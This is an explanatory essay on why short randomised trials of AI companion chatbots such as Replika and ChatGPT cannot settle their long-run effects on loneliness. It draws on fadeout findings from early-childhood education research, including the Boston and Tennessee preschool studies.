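# Why short-term studies of AI companions may mislead judgments about long-run safety

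## Social AI and the short trials behind the claims of benefit

Social AI means AI systems that people use for company, emotional support or a relationship. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes companion-first products, assistant-first models that people repurpose for emotional support, and therapeutic chatbots, which deliver a structured treatment. Replika, a companion-first product, offers each user one artificial friend to talk to day after day. ChatGPT is a general assistant that people also turn to for comfort. More than 660 million people have talked with XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion chatbot, and Snap reported over 150 million users for My AI, the chatbot inside its social network, soon after its release.

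Companies sell companions partly as a remedy for loneliness, which psychologists define as an unpleasant gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* after Replika's chief executive and her investors told them that people use the app because they are lonely, and that it helps. Critics fear displacement, in which AI use replaces time or contact with people. Both claims are about months and years of use, but the main randomised trials last between fifteen minutes and six weeks. Li and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and rate the evidence that companion systems reduce loneliness in a sustained way as only "emerging".

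### What a trial measures

A randomised trial assigns people to conditions by chance. Suppose 200 volunteers each toss a coin. Those who get heads chat with an AI companion every evening for a month, and those who get tails carry on as before. Because the coin decides who chats, the two groups should start out alike on average in loneliness, age, health and everything else, including things no one measured. If they differ a month later by more than luck would explain, the chatting caused the difference. The people who got tails are the control group, and their results show roughly what would have happened without the chats. Some control groups do nothing, some wait their turn for the product, and some do another activity of similar effort, such as journaling or word games, which is called an active control.

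In the last of their experiments, De Freitas and colleagues gave people fifteen minutes with either a caring companion chatbot or a bot that would help only with grammar, sums and unit conversion. Among the 713 people in the analysis, loneliness afterwards averaged 25.6 on a 100-point scale in the companion group and 36.9 in the other group. Whether this 11.3-point gap is large depends on how widely individual scores spread around their average, so researchers divide the gap by a measure of that spread, the standard deviation (SD). This gives an effect size of 0.40 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the companion group was less lonely than about 66% of the comparison group.

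A different 713 people would have produced a slightly different estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that it would contain the true effect in 95 out of 100 such studies. For an effect of 0.40 SD in a study of this size, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 0.55 SD. When an interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

Two reviews of conversational agents for older people show why a control group matters more than a narrow interval. *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* pooled the before-and-after change among users in ten studies and found that loneliness fell by 0.35 SD (interval 0.18 to 0.52). Without a control group, this change can't be attributed to the agents. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three randomised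 trials, in which 95 people were given an agent and 95 were not. It estimated a larger reduction of 0.67 SD, but the interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 SD to an increase of 1.23 SD. These trials do test the agents' effect, but they were too few and their results too inconsistent to determine it.

### One point on a curve

Every effect has a date attached. Let Y(t) stand for the outcome, say loneliness, at time t after a trial begins. Then:

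effect(t) = average Y(t) of everyone assigned to use − average Y(t) of everyone assigned not to use

When the outcome is loneliness, a negative effect is an improvement. Analysts count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who gave up on the chatbot in the first week, because quitters may differ from stayers in ways that also affect loneliness. If analysts dropped the quitters, the comparison would no longer be random.

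A four-week trial estimates the effect at four weeks, and at a few earlier points if it includes weekly surveys. It provides very little evidence about later effects. Data from a four-week trial could not distinguish between the four invented curves below, which show the effect on loneliness in standard deviations.

| Course of the true effect | Week 4 | Week 16 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays level | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
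| Halves every four weeks from week 4 | −0.20 | −0.025 | 0.00 |
| Worsens by 0.0125 a week throughout | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| Improves by 0.005 a week throughout | −0.20 | −0.26 | −0.44 |

Weekly surveys would not help much. On the worsening curve, the effect changes by less than 0.04 SD between week 1 and week 4, which a trial with a thousand people would probably not detect. Someone who took the week-4 result as the permanent effect would overrate the product on the second and third curves and underrate it on the fourth.

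### Three long-run questions

People who ask whether social AI is good for its users in the long run may mean any of three questions. Suppose a woman chats with a companion every evening for two years and then stops. The first question is whether, while she was still using the app in the second year, she was less lonely than she would have been without it. The second is what effects remain a year after she deletes it. She may have become more confident with other people, or she may have lost the friends she stopped calling. The third is how the whole episode affected her life, counting the good months, the bad months, and consequences that aren't measured by loneliness scales, such as whether she married or got a particular job.

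A companion app could bring relief every evening but have no lasting effect, or cause harm only after a person stops using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than people who gave it up for a day. This seems at odds with the evidence of relief after a single chat but does not contradict it.

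The cumulative effect can also differ in sign from the effect at a given moment. On the worsening curve in the table, users are better off than non-users for the first 20 weeks and worse off after that. By week 40 the losses have offset the earlier gains, and by the end of the year the users are worse off overall. An evaluator who measured at week 4, or even at week 16, would have recorded a benefit.

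### Design and scale of the main trials

De Freitas and colleagues ran several experiments, the longest lasting a week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) tested Replika. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, a well-being app for students built around a chatbot called Sunnie.

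| Trial | Length and dose | Comparison | People | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 15 minutes | A human stranger, YouTube, or nothing | 601 recruited, 227 analysed | Fell after the chatbot and after the human |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 7 days, 15 minutes a day | A daily survey only | 676 finished | Lower than in controls just after chatting |
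| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days, 10 minutes a day | Word games | 183 recruited, 155 finished | No significant difference |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Other versions of the same chatbot | 981 | No significant effect of version |
| Cachia and colleagues | 6 weeks, at least 2 days a week | Waiting list | 486 | Fell in both groups, faster with the app |

### Relief after a session, and across a week

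The best-supported finding is that people feel less lonely right after a conversation. In the single-session experiment, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 points with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a human. It fell by about 3 points with YouTube, a change that was not statistically significant, and rose by about 5 among people who sat alone with their thoughts.

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as relief "on par only with interacting with another person". That person was a stranger from the same pool of paid online workers, typing into the same chat window for 15 minutes. An evening with a friend would have been a harder standard. The groups were also small, with between 32 and 58 people in the analysis, partly because half of the recruits failed a comprehension check and were excluded. The results held when the researchers included those people.

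A larger single-session experiment, with 1,381 people, helped show which features of a chatbot matter. All three of its bots ran on GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the caring companion and by 2.1 with a businesslike assistant, but did not fall with the bot limited to grammar and arithmetic. The people who felt heard were the ones who felt less lonely. A general assistant can therefore provide some relief too, though much less if its makers have told it to be formal.

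In the week-long experiment, run in April 2024, one group chatted for 15 minutes a day and rated its loneliness before and after each session, while the control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Averaged over the week, the chatting group's loneliness fell 0.20 SD, from 36.6 points before a session to 30.7 after it. Its after-session scores were lower than the controls' scores on all seven days, and the difference was significant on four. The gap did not change detectably over the week.

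This is good evidence that the relief comes back each day, but much weaker evidence that it lasts until the next. The main comparison is between people who have just finished chatting and people who have just opened a survey. The before-session scores are more informative here, since a night has usually passed since the last chat. They averaged 36.6, while the control group's averages on days 2, 3 and 5 were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1, so the chatting group seems to have started each new session about as lonely as people who had never used the chatbot. Loneliness also fell by 1.4 points a day in the control group, and De Freitas and colleagues suspect this is because the daily questions themselves felt caring.

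More people dropped out of the chatting group (23%) than the control group (14%), which is expected because chatting took twenty minutes and the control task took under two. If the people who left were those who found the bot tiresome, the results from those who stayed would make it look better than it is. But analyses that included the dropouts gave similar results, so dropout is a smaller concern than the timing of the measurements.

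### Several weeks against word games or a waiting list

Guingrich and Graziano used a stricter comparison than a survey. Their control group played the New York Times crossword, Wordle and Connections for as long each day as the other group chatted with Replika. Both groups therefore took up a new daily screen activity that involved some typing, and a researcher checked screenshots from both. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly on a 20-item loneliness scale, on a measure of social health, or in how helpful or harmful they thought the activity had been for their relationships.

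The null result from 155 people does not rule out a small benefit or harm. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.3 SD either side of the estimate. It could therefore include a benefit as large as the 0.20 SD that De Freitas and colleagues found after each session, or a harm of the same size. The trial does make a large change in either direction unlikely within three weeks, at ten minutes a day, among people who had not sought out a companion.

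The groups differed on only one measure, a three-item scale of desire to connect. Replika users scored higher on days 7 and 14, at about 1.9 against 1.5 out of 5, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the higher scores as a greater wish to connect with other people. The items cover whether the person wants or needs company, support or someone to talk to right now, so the scores could equally reflect a need that the chatbot had aroused but not met.

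Participants in the trial who thought Replika had a more humanlike mind also said that it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better, but their scores on the social health scale showed no such pattern. Their self-reports alone would therefore suggest more benefit than the scale supports.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, who assigned 89 people to chat with a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot about personal matters for ten minutes a day and left 60 others to use AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. Five weeks may be too short for dependency to appear, or attachment may not usually lead to dependency.

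The Flourish trial is the most favourable of the longer ones. Cachia and colleagues recruited students at three American colleges in the autumn of 2024 and asked half of them to use the app at least two days a week. Loneliness fell in both groups over the six weeks, as it often does in an autumn term when students are making friends. It fell slightly faster in the app group, by an extra 0.05 scale points every two weeks, or about 0.15 points by the end (p = 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred). The gap in positive mood was clearer, at 0.33 SD in week 6, but there was no gap in depression, anxiety or stress.

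Flourish is also an unusual kind of social AI. Many of the exercises Sunnie recommends ask the student to compliment someone or have a proper conversation with another person, and Cachia and colleagues suspect that these exercises account for some of the gain in belonging. A companion whose makers want users to have long conversations with it might not recommend such exercises, so applying the result to Replika requires further argument.

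Three of the trial's six researchers have close ties to the product. Cachia and Zhao work for Flourish Science, which developed the app, and sit on its board. De Freitas, who also led the loneliness experiments described above, advises the company and holds shares in it. The other three, who ran recruitment and data collection on the campuses, declare no conflicts. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, and these ties do not make the results wrong. But people with a stake in the outcome chose to compare the app with a waiting list, which is a lenient test. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that the results may have been affected by students feeling supported or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

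### A trial with no chatbot-free group

The trial by Fang and colleagues, with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, is the largest of those that ran for several weeks. Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine versions of ChatGPT, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with open-ended, personal or non-personal conversation. The results are easy to misread because the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

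The main result therefore only compares versions of the chatbot. Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the assigned version on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence or problematic use. (The paper's original text, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reported small differences between versions.) Within four weeks, it seems to have mattered little whether the chatbot spoke or typed. But the comparison would have come out the same if all nine versions had helped people equally or harmed them equally. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole sample, but without a chatbot-free group, the trial can't show whether ChatGPT contributed to either change.

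The finding that drew attention, however, was that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This is a correlation, because the trial randomly assigned the version but let participants choose how long to use it.

A participant whose marriage breaks up in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth and chatting for an hour a night. The chatting may have made him lonelier by keeping him from calling his brother. It may have had no effect, and the break-up may explain both the loneliness and the hours. Or it may have helped, and he would have been lonelier without it. All three explanations would produce the same correlation between heavy use and loneliness. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a companion paper that draws on the same trial, gives some support to the second explanation, because loneliness at the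 start of the study was also associated with worse well-being. Heavy use could still be harmful, though, since lonely people may be the ones it harms.

### From weeks to years

There is little randomised evidence beyond six weeks. *Digital bridges to social connection*, a meta-analysis of digital interventions for loneliness, includes two studies of chatbot-based conversational robots. Their pooled effect was close to zero (−0.08, interval −0.64 to 0.48), but the interval is wide enough to include both a worthwhile benefit and a worrying harm. A four-month follow-up in one of the studies showed no effect.

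Claims about the long run go beyond the evidence from short trials, sometimes within a single paper. De Freitas and colleagues limit their conclusion to "the time scales of a day and a week" and call the effect of much longer use an open question. In the same discussion, they suggest that companions could be a scalable tool against a "severe loneliness crisis". The start of the paper describes this crisis as one of chronic loneliness, which is associated with depression and poor physical health, but the studies measured how lonely people felt at the moment they were asked.

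Inferring long-run benefit from momentary relief treats relief as a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that stands in for the later one that matters. Relief might be a good surrogate, since people who feel calmer and better understood each evening may have more to give to the people around them. But De Freitas and colleagues describe loneliness as a state that urges people to seek connection. If so, a chatbot that reduces that urge every night could leave someone with fewer friends after a year, even if each session made them feel better. The results of a one-week experiment would be consistent with either outcome.

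Press coverage stretched the claim further. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article quoted the finding, including the word "momentary", then quoted De Freitas on "benefits characteristic of social bonds" and an outside marketing professor, Erik Hermann, on meeting "fundamental psychological needs". Knowledge at Wharton's *AI chat bots can be your companions* presented the research as showing how companions can help combat the "loneliness epidemic".

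The trial by Fang and colleagues was also overinterpreted, but as evidence of harm. MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT* lists the headlines, including Gizmodo's "Lonely People Are Even Sadder After Using Chatbots" and a Vice story about heavy users becoming emotionally addicted. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a news summary, says ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". The trial cannot support either claim, because every participant used the chatbot.

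Reassurance about addiction rests on a follow-up survey that Guingrich and Graziano ran four weeks after their trial ended. Of the 65 people who replied in each group, 62% had continued with the word games after the trial, but only 22% had continued with Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this result as a complication for the claim that companions are inherently addictive. That is fair for the average participant, since most people paid to try Replika drop it when the payments stop. But worries about dependence concern the minority who keep using it. Six of the 65 in the Replika group (about one in eleven) said they were still using it at the follow-up. The trial took no measurements after that point, which was seven weeks after the first chat.

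## Why gains from early-childhood programmes fade

Research on early education has the long follow-ups that trials of AI companions lack. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested children at the end of preschool programmes and again months or years later. By the later test, the programme's effect has usually shrunk, which researchers call fadeout.

Suppose a maths programme leaves four-year-olds 0.30 SD ahead of a control group, and a year later they are 0.10 SD ahead. The persistence rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, and the other 67% of the effect has faded. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) uses this example and requires both measurements to be of the same outcome. If the second test covered reading, it would instead show whether maths teaching helps with reading. Fadeout means that the children's lead over the control group has narrowed, not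 that they have got worse at maths. Both groups probably know far more at five than they did at four.

### How much is left after a year

Watts and colleagues gathered 87 comparisons between a programme and a control group from randomised trials that retested children at least six months after the programme ended. The programmes, for children from birth to age 14, ranged from preschool and reading tuition to lessons on avoiding drugs, and lasted just over seven months on average. The average effect fell from 0.30 standard deviations at the end of the programme to 0.21 after six to twelve months and 0.07 after one to two years.

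Most of the studies stopped after the first follow-up, so these three figures do not track one group of children over time. The later averages are based on few outcomes, and the table shows how many there were and how large the effects on those same outcomes had been when the programmes ended.

| Time since the programme ended | Outcomes | Effect at programme end (SD) | Effect at follow-up (SD) |
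|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 431 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 1 to 2 years | 90 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| 2 to 3 years | 33 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 3 to 4 years | 30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| More than 4 years | 13 | 0.49 | 0.14 |

The data give no good reason to believe that effects recover after the second year. The effects in the last column rise from 0.07 to 0.14 SD, but the outcomes that researchers followed for more than three years had larger effects to begin with. In every row after the first, a little under a third of the original effect is left. The similarity of these shares could be a coincidence, because the numbers are small and the later estimates are imprecise.

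Fadeout was also very common. Of 199 effects above 0.20 SD at the end of a programme, only 37 (19%) had not shrunk one year later. Watts and colleagues found nothing obvious that the 37 had in common. The true share of lasting gains could be somewhat higher, because large measured effects are more likely than most to be overestimates, and overestimates tend to shrink at the next measurement even if the children have lost nothing.

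Bailey, Duncan and Cunha (2020) describe a meta-analysis of 51 studies of programmes to improve academic skills in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations at the end of the programmes, and 0.10 in the studies that tested students again three or four months later. They know of no meta-analysis of programmes teaching children specific skills in which the gains lasted in full.

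### Forecasting a later effect from an early one

Watts and colleagues then asked how well someone who knew only the effect at the end of a programme could predict the effect at follow-up. The line that best fitted their data was:

effect after 6 to 12 months = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at programme end

The forecast is about 0.20 SD (0.06 + 0.138) for a programme with an initial effect of 0.30 SD, and about 0.13 SD (0.06 + 0.069) for one with an initial effect of 0.15 SD. These forecasts are 66% and 86% of the initial effects, respectively.

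The smaller effect seems to last better only because both forecasts include the same 0.06, which makes up nearly half of the smaller one. Improving the weaker programme until its initial effect was 0.30 SD would add 0.15 SD at the end of the programme but only 0.07 SD at follow-up. The 0.46 is the share of such an extra gain that lasts. Watts and colleagues call it the conditional persistence rate, and it differs from the simple persistence rate in the maths example, which divides one effect by another.

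Taken literally, the 0.06 means a programme with no measurable effect at the end would have a small one a year later. Programmes may help children in ways the first test misses, and some have had effects in adulthood after their test-score gains had faded. But Watts and colleagues warn that the 0.06 may partly reflect error and the peculiarities of individual studies, in which case it might not appear in a new setting. Chance error in the first measurements could also flatten the line and raise its starting point.

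The equation describes an average, and programmes varied widely around it. The conditional persistence rate had a standard deviation of 0.24 across studies, so a rate of 0.25 or 0.65 would not be unusual. The forecast also becomes much less accurate with time. At one to two years the rate was 0.17, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### Why programme features barely improve the forecast

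Researchers have proposed many programme features that should make gains last longer, such as starting earlier, running longer, involving parents or teaching a wider range of skills. Watts and colleagues tested twelve such features and found no type of programme whose effects persisted in full. Two features seemed to matter at six to twelve months. The conditional persistence rate was 0.56 in programmes for children over seven and 0.33 in those for younger children, and it was 0.49 in programmes with a narrow focus and 0.15 in broad ones. With twelve features tested, either difference could have arisen by chance, and the age difference was reversed at one to two years.

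Programme features add little to the forecast mainly because the initial effect already captures most of what is predictable. For example, gains appear more durable in programmes for older children mostly because those programmes start with smaller effects. Their average effect went from 0.21 SD to 0.19, while the average for younger children fell from 0.42 to 0.24. If a programme of each kind starts with an effect of 0.30 SD, the separate equations for the two age groups forecast similar later effects, 0.21 SD for the younger children and 0.20 SD for the older ones.

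The same thing happened across the whole dataset. The standard deviation of follow-up effects between studies fell from 0.23 to 0.11 once the analysis included the initial effect, and adding the programme features did not reduce it further. Some of these tests were weak. For example, only 5% of the outcomes came from programmes that gave children extra school time. The remaining differences may have come from local circumstances that no list of features would capture.

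Economists such as James Heckman have argued that preschool produces its long-run benefits mainly through social and emotional skills, and some researchers infer that gains in those skills last when gains in test scores do not. This theory is especially relevant to AI companions, because loneliness and friendship are closer to social skills than to arithmetic. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, compared how well the two kinds of gains lasted in 86 trials with 56,662 participants. The conditional persistence rates were similar at six to twelve months. At one to two years, cognitive gains persisted slightly better, if anything. So a company could not assume that its product's benefits will last just because they are social or emotional.

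### How the control group closes the gap

In the best-documented case, the control group caught up. Researchers tested Building Blocks, a preschool maths curriculum, with 834 children in Buffalo and Boston by randomly assigning whole schools to use it or not. Bailey and colleagues report that the children who had the curriculum finished preschool 0.63 SD ahead, an unusually large effect. About 40% of that lead remained two years later, and almost none by fourth grade. Both groups kept learning after preschool, but the control group learned faster, probably because elementary schools teach much of what Building Blocks had taught early.

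Some educators prefer to call this "catch-up", which sounds more positive. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026) argue in the magazine *Education Next* that if the control group has caught up, the children who attended are doing no better than they would have without the programme. If both groups come from poor families, both may also still be behind better-off children, and that gap was the reason for running the programme.

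If catch-up explained most fadeout, gains should fade fastest in skills that nearly every child eventually masters, such as naming letters. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, mostly with measures of reading and language. Gains in these commonly mastered skills did not fade faster than gains in open-ended ones such as vocabulary, and in some analyses they faded slightly less. So although catch-up describes well what happened to the Building Blocks children, it is not a good way to predict which gains will last.

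Children also forget what they don't practise. A year after Building Blocks ended, the children who had received it were more likely than the control group to miss questions they had previously answered correctly. This difference accounted for about a quarter of that year's fadeout, not counting anything the children had forgotten and then relearned. Forgetting and catch-up can together make the groups converge, even in the same classroom, because children who know more have more to forget, while an ordinary lesson teaches more to those who know less.

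Later schooling may also waste the early gain. A child who arrives at kindergarten able to add may spend the year learning to count. If so, better schools should preserve the effects of preschool, though they could also help the control group catch up. The evidence is mixed. Bailey, Watts and Hart cite a 2019 study by Rucker Johnson and Kirabo Jackson in which the effects of Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families, lasted longer for children who went on to better-funded schools. They also cite an experiment in which Pedro Carneiro and colleagues randomly assigned pupils to classrooms each year. The benefits of an effective teacher faded just as much when the next teacher was also effective.

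Finally, some early gains may partly reflect the test used. If a programme teaches shapes and its designers then test shapes, the children will score well without having learned much mathematics. Bailey and colleagues report that effects on tests written by the researchers are about twice as large as effects on independent tests. A study that switched from the researchers' tests to independent ones would show fadeout even if no child had lost anything. Such a switch can't explain the results of Watts and colleagues, whose main analysis only compared scores on the same measure. Full-day preschool also affects much more than a few test items, and its effects on broad tests fade too.

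### The preschool experiment with random classmates

Most evidence about later environments is hard to interpret because children who attend good preschools often go on to good schools. *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow?* (List and Uchida, 2024) addresses this problem by using two random assignments. Between 2010 and 2013, a preschool project in Chicago Heights, a low-income area south of Chicago, randomly chose some three- and four-year-olds to be offered full-day preschool and offered nothing to a control group. The local school district then randomly assigned pupils to classrooms throughout elementary school, so chance also determined how many of each child's later classmates had been offered preschool.

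At the end of preschool, the children who had been offered a place were 0.13 SD ahead of the control group in cognitive skills. In grades 2 to 5, the size of their lead depended on how many of their classmates were also from the preschool group. Those with relatively many such classmates (though still a minority of the class) were 0.26 SD ahead, while those with few were only 0.03 SD ahead, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The average pupil had about 19 classmates, fewer than two of them from the preschool group. Each additional classmate from that group raised a preschool child's score by about 0.10 SD and had no detectable effect on other pupils.

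The benefit is more likely to come from friendships than from the preschool children being cleverer or better behaved and so making the classroom a better place to learn. List and Uchida found that the effect barely changed when they accounted for classmates' earlier scores, disciplinary records and absences. The estimated benefit was larger when a classmate had been in the child's own preschool class (0.21 SD against 0.09), although few children had such a classmate and the difference could be due to chance. List and Uchida suggest that similar ties may help to explain why the effects of the Abecedarian project, a programme in North Carolina, lasted unusually well, since nearly all its children lived in one town and attended the same school system.

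The experiment shows that a persistence rate depends on the classroom as well as the programme. The same preschool had a rate of about 200% in one kind of classroom and about 23% in another. List and Uchida also argue that preschool would bring its largest benefits if every child received it. That is plausible, but their data mostly cover classrooms in which at most about three pupils in ten had been offered preschool, and the benefit of an extra preschool classmate might level off well before every pupil has been offered it. The district's records also covered only 203 of the children offered preschool and 440 of the control group, so the exact figures could change in a larger study.

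### What carries over to AI companions

Researchers measure fadeout after preschool has ended, but a person may keep using a companion for years. The numerical persistence rate therefore does not carry over to companions. If a companion reduced loneliness by 0.20 SD in a four-week trial, multiplying that by the persistence rate of 0.46 would not give its effect on someone still using it after a year. The effect might be the same, or it might have changed because the person had grown bored, become attached, or stopped seeing friends.

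Bailey, Watts and Hart discuss a similar objection to their own field, that there is no more reason to expect a school programme's effects to last than to expect people who stop exercising to keep weight off. They answer that people invest in education because they expect children to keep the skills they learn. Much of what a companion provides is more like exercise, since a comforting chat isn't meant to comfort the user months later. *Computational Modeling of Interventions for Developmental Disorders* draws on simulations of child development in which benefits lasted if the change to the child's environment was permanent, but often faded if it was temporary. Simulations of children are weak evidence about adults and chatbots, but the distinction between permanent and temporary changes applies to both.

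Fadeout research is more relevant to people who stop using a companion. Even for them, the 0.46 figure comes from children's test scores and behaviour after months of teaching, and there is no reason why effects on adult loneliness should fade at the same rate. The companion trials can't provide a rate either, because the relief that De Freitas and colleagues measured seemed mostly gone by the next day's session, and Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness to follow up.

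The mechanisms may apply to AI companions better than the number does, although this is reasoning by analogy and not a finding. Catch-up has the most plausible counterpart, because many lonely people recover without help. For example, half of a group of students who arrive at a university knowing no one might get a companion app in September and be less lonely than the rest by October. By April, most of the others might have found friends, and the difference would be gone. The app users would still have benefited from a better autumn, but a four-week trial would have measured the effect near its peak. The fall in loneliness among students on the waiting list for Flourish fits this account.

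If the app users had put less effort into meeting people, the other students could even overtake them and be less lonely than them by April. But people who have been lonely for ten years are unlikely to recover in the next six months, so a control group of such people would catch up much less. Two trials, one among new students and the other among housebound widowers, could find the same effect at four weeks and very different effects after a year.

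The decay of unused skills can explain fading gains from an AI companion only if the companion teaches something. A student who stops doing Flourish's social exercises, for example, may get out of the habit, but a user who simply enjoys Replika's company has no equivalent skill to lose. People who mostly talk to a chatbot might get worse at talking to other people, but that would be a new harm rather than a fading gain.

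Later environments probably matter for companion users too. A companion might give a shy man the confidence to join a choir, which may keep him company after he deletes the app, but the same confidence may do him little good if he lives alone in a village with nothing to join. The problem of tests that closely match the teaching has a weaker parallel here. Companions don't drill users on the items of a loneliness scale, but asking people how they feel right after a soothing conversation measures something close to what the conversation was meant to achieve.

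The classmates result does not transfer directly, since it depended on children learning alongside others they already knew. But it reveals a gap in the companion trials, which assign individuals whose friends mostly aren't taking part and so would miss the effects of friends using companions too. If all of someone's friends used them, those friends might be less available in the evenings, or they might be less needy and better company.

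Psychological treatment may be a closer comparison than preschool for some products, and its effects often last. Bailey and colleagues name cognitive behavioural therapy for adults, and several treatments for antisocial behaviour, as possible exceptions to fadeout. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, a meta-analysis, classed only 10% of the effects measured against a control group as having faded. This evidence may be too favourable, because the people who develop therapies often help to evaluate them, and Bailey and colleagues worry that studies of cognitive behavioural therapy do not report all their outcomes. Still, a chatbot that teaches someone a technique for handling bad nights could have lasting effects, because the person can use the technique after deleting the app. A companion that only provides company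 would have less lasting effect, unless that company had changed something else in the person's life.

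## Late effects that early scores do not predict

When a gain fades, early scores exaggerate the lasting benefit but still show the correct direction of the effect. Two large randomised studies of American public preschools found that early scores can mislead more seriously. In Boston, preschool had no detectable effect on children's test scores at school, but it increased the share who went to college. In Tennessee, children who attended preschool were ahead of the control group when they finished it but behind by about age twelve.

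### Boston: more college without higher test scores

Boston's public preschools could not take every child who applied. Families ranked the programmes they wanted, and the city gave priority to children who lived nearby or had a sibling at the school. When children had equal priority, a random number determined who got the place. Gray-Lobe, Pathak and Walters (2022) treated these tie-breaks as an experiment in *The Long-Term Effects of Universal Preschool in Boston*. They report that the random number determined offers for 4,215 of the 8,786 four-year-olds who first applied between 1997 and 2003.

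The lottery decided who received an offer, but some families declined and some children got in by another route. To estimate the effect of attending, the researchers scaled up the difference in outcomes between winners and losers. For example, if winning raised attendance by 50 percentage points and college enrolment by 4, the estimated effect of attending on enrolment would be 8 points.

They then looked for the applicants in national college records, up to about 20 years after preschool. Attending preschool raised the share who started college on time by 8.3 percentage points, from 46%. It also raised high-school graduation by 6.0 points and the share who took the SAT, a college admissions test, by 8.5 points. But its effects on state test scores from grade 3 to grade 10 were all small and statistically insignificant. Other researchers who tested later cohorts in the same programme found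 gains during preschool that had disappeared by elementary school. Even with twelve years of data, an evaluator who relied on test scores would have concluded that the programme had no lasting effect.

Behaviour was a better indicator than test scores, but only from high school. Preschool made no difference to behaviour in middle school, but in high school the children who had attended were 0.17 SD better on an index of disciplinary outcomes, and fewer of them went to juvenile detention. Preschool may have improved self-control or commitment to school in ways that the tests did not measure. That would explain the college result, but the lottery can't be used to establish that better behaviour caused it.

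The effect on ever enrolling in college was 5.4 points, smaller than the 8.3 for enrolling on time, so some of the extra on-time students would probably have enrolled later anyway. The estimates for finishing a degree are positive but imprecise, because the youngest applicants had not had time to graduate.

The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, urged caution because so many other studies had found fadeout. It argued that if later schooling wipes out the early gains, later schooling should also determine who goes to college. This objection assumes that preschool affects college attendance mainly through the skills that fade, and the Boston results cast doubt on that. But the institute's call for more evidence is reasonable, since the results come from one city's programme. The programme doesn't seem to have been exceptionally good. Principals chose their own curricula, and a survey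 soon after the study period found problems with teaching, sanitation and safety.

### Tennessee: an early lead that reversed

Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior*, followed 2,990 children from low-income families who had applied to 79 oversubscribed preschool sites. Of these children, 1,852 were randomly offered a place and 1,138 were put on a waiting list. The researchers also tested 1,076 of the children, with their parents' consent. At the end of the preschool year, the children in the programme were ahead, especially in literacy. Most of the lead had disappeared by the end of kindergarten, and on later state tests the children who had been offered a place did worse than those on the waiting list.

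| State test | Effect of an offer, grade 3 (SD) | Effect of an offer, grade 6 (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or English | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.13 |
| Maths | −0.12 | −0.18 |
| Science | −0.10 | −0.13 |

These figures understate the effect of attending, because 34% of the waiting-list group got into the programme anyway and 13% of those with an offer did not attend. Durkin and colleagues estimate that attending lowered sixth-grade maths scores by 0.33 SD. By then, 23.1% of the children with an offer had broken school rules at least once, compared with 18.5% of the others. Children with an offer were also more likely to be receiving special education (11.7% compared with 8.4%).

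The early gain was measured only in the subset of children whose parents had consented to extra tests, and in the first year only 24% of parents had. The subset's sixth-grade scores showed the same pattern, with a maths effect of −0.11 SD, so the reversal does not seem to come from comparing different children. A change of test does not explain why the lead vanished either. The subset took the researchers' own tests every year until third grade, and by then nearly all the effects on those tests had also turned slightly negative, though most were not significant.

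Some of the control children attended other programmes. Among 306 children in the subset who did not attend the state programme, 63% were with a parent, relative or other carer, and most of the rest were in Head Start or private centres. If these alternatives were good, they would make any benefit of the state programme look smaller. But they could explain the whole deficit only if they were much better than the state's own classrooms.

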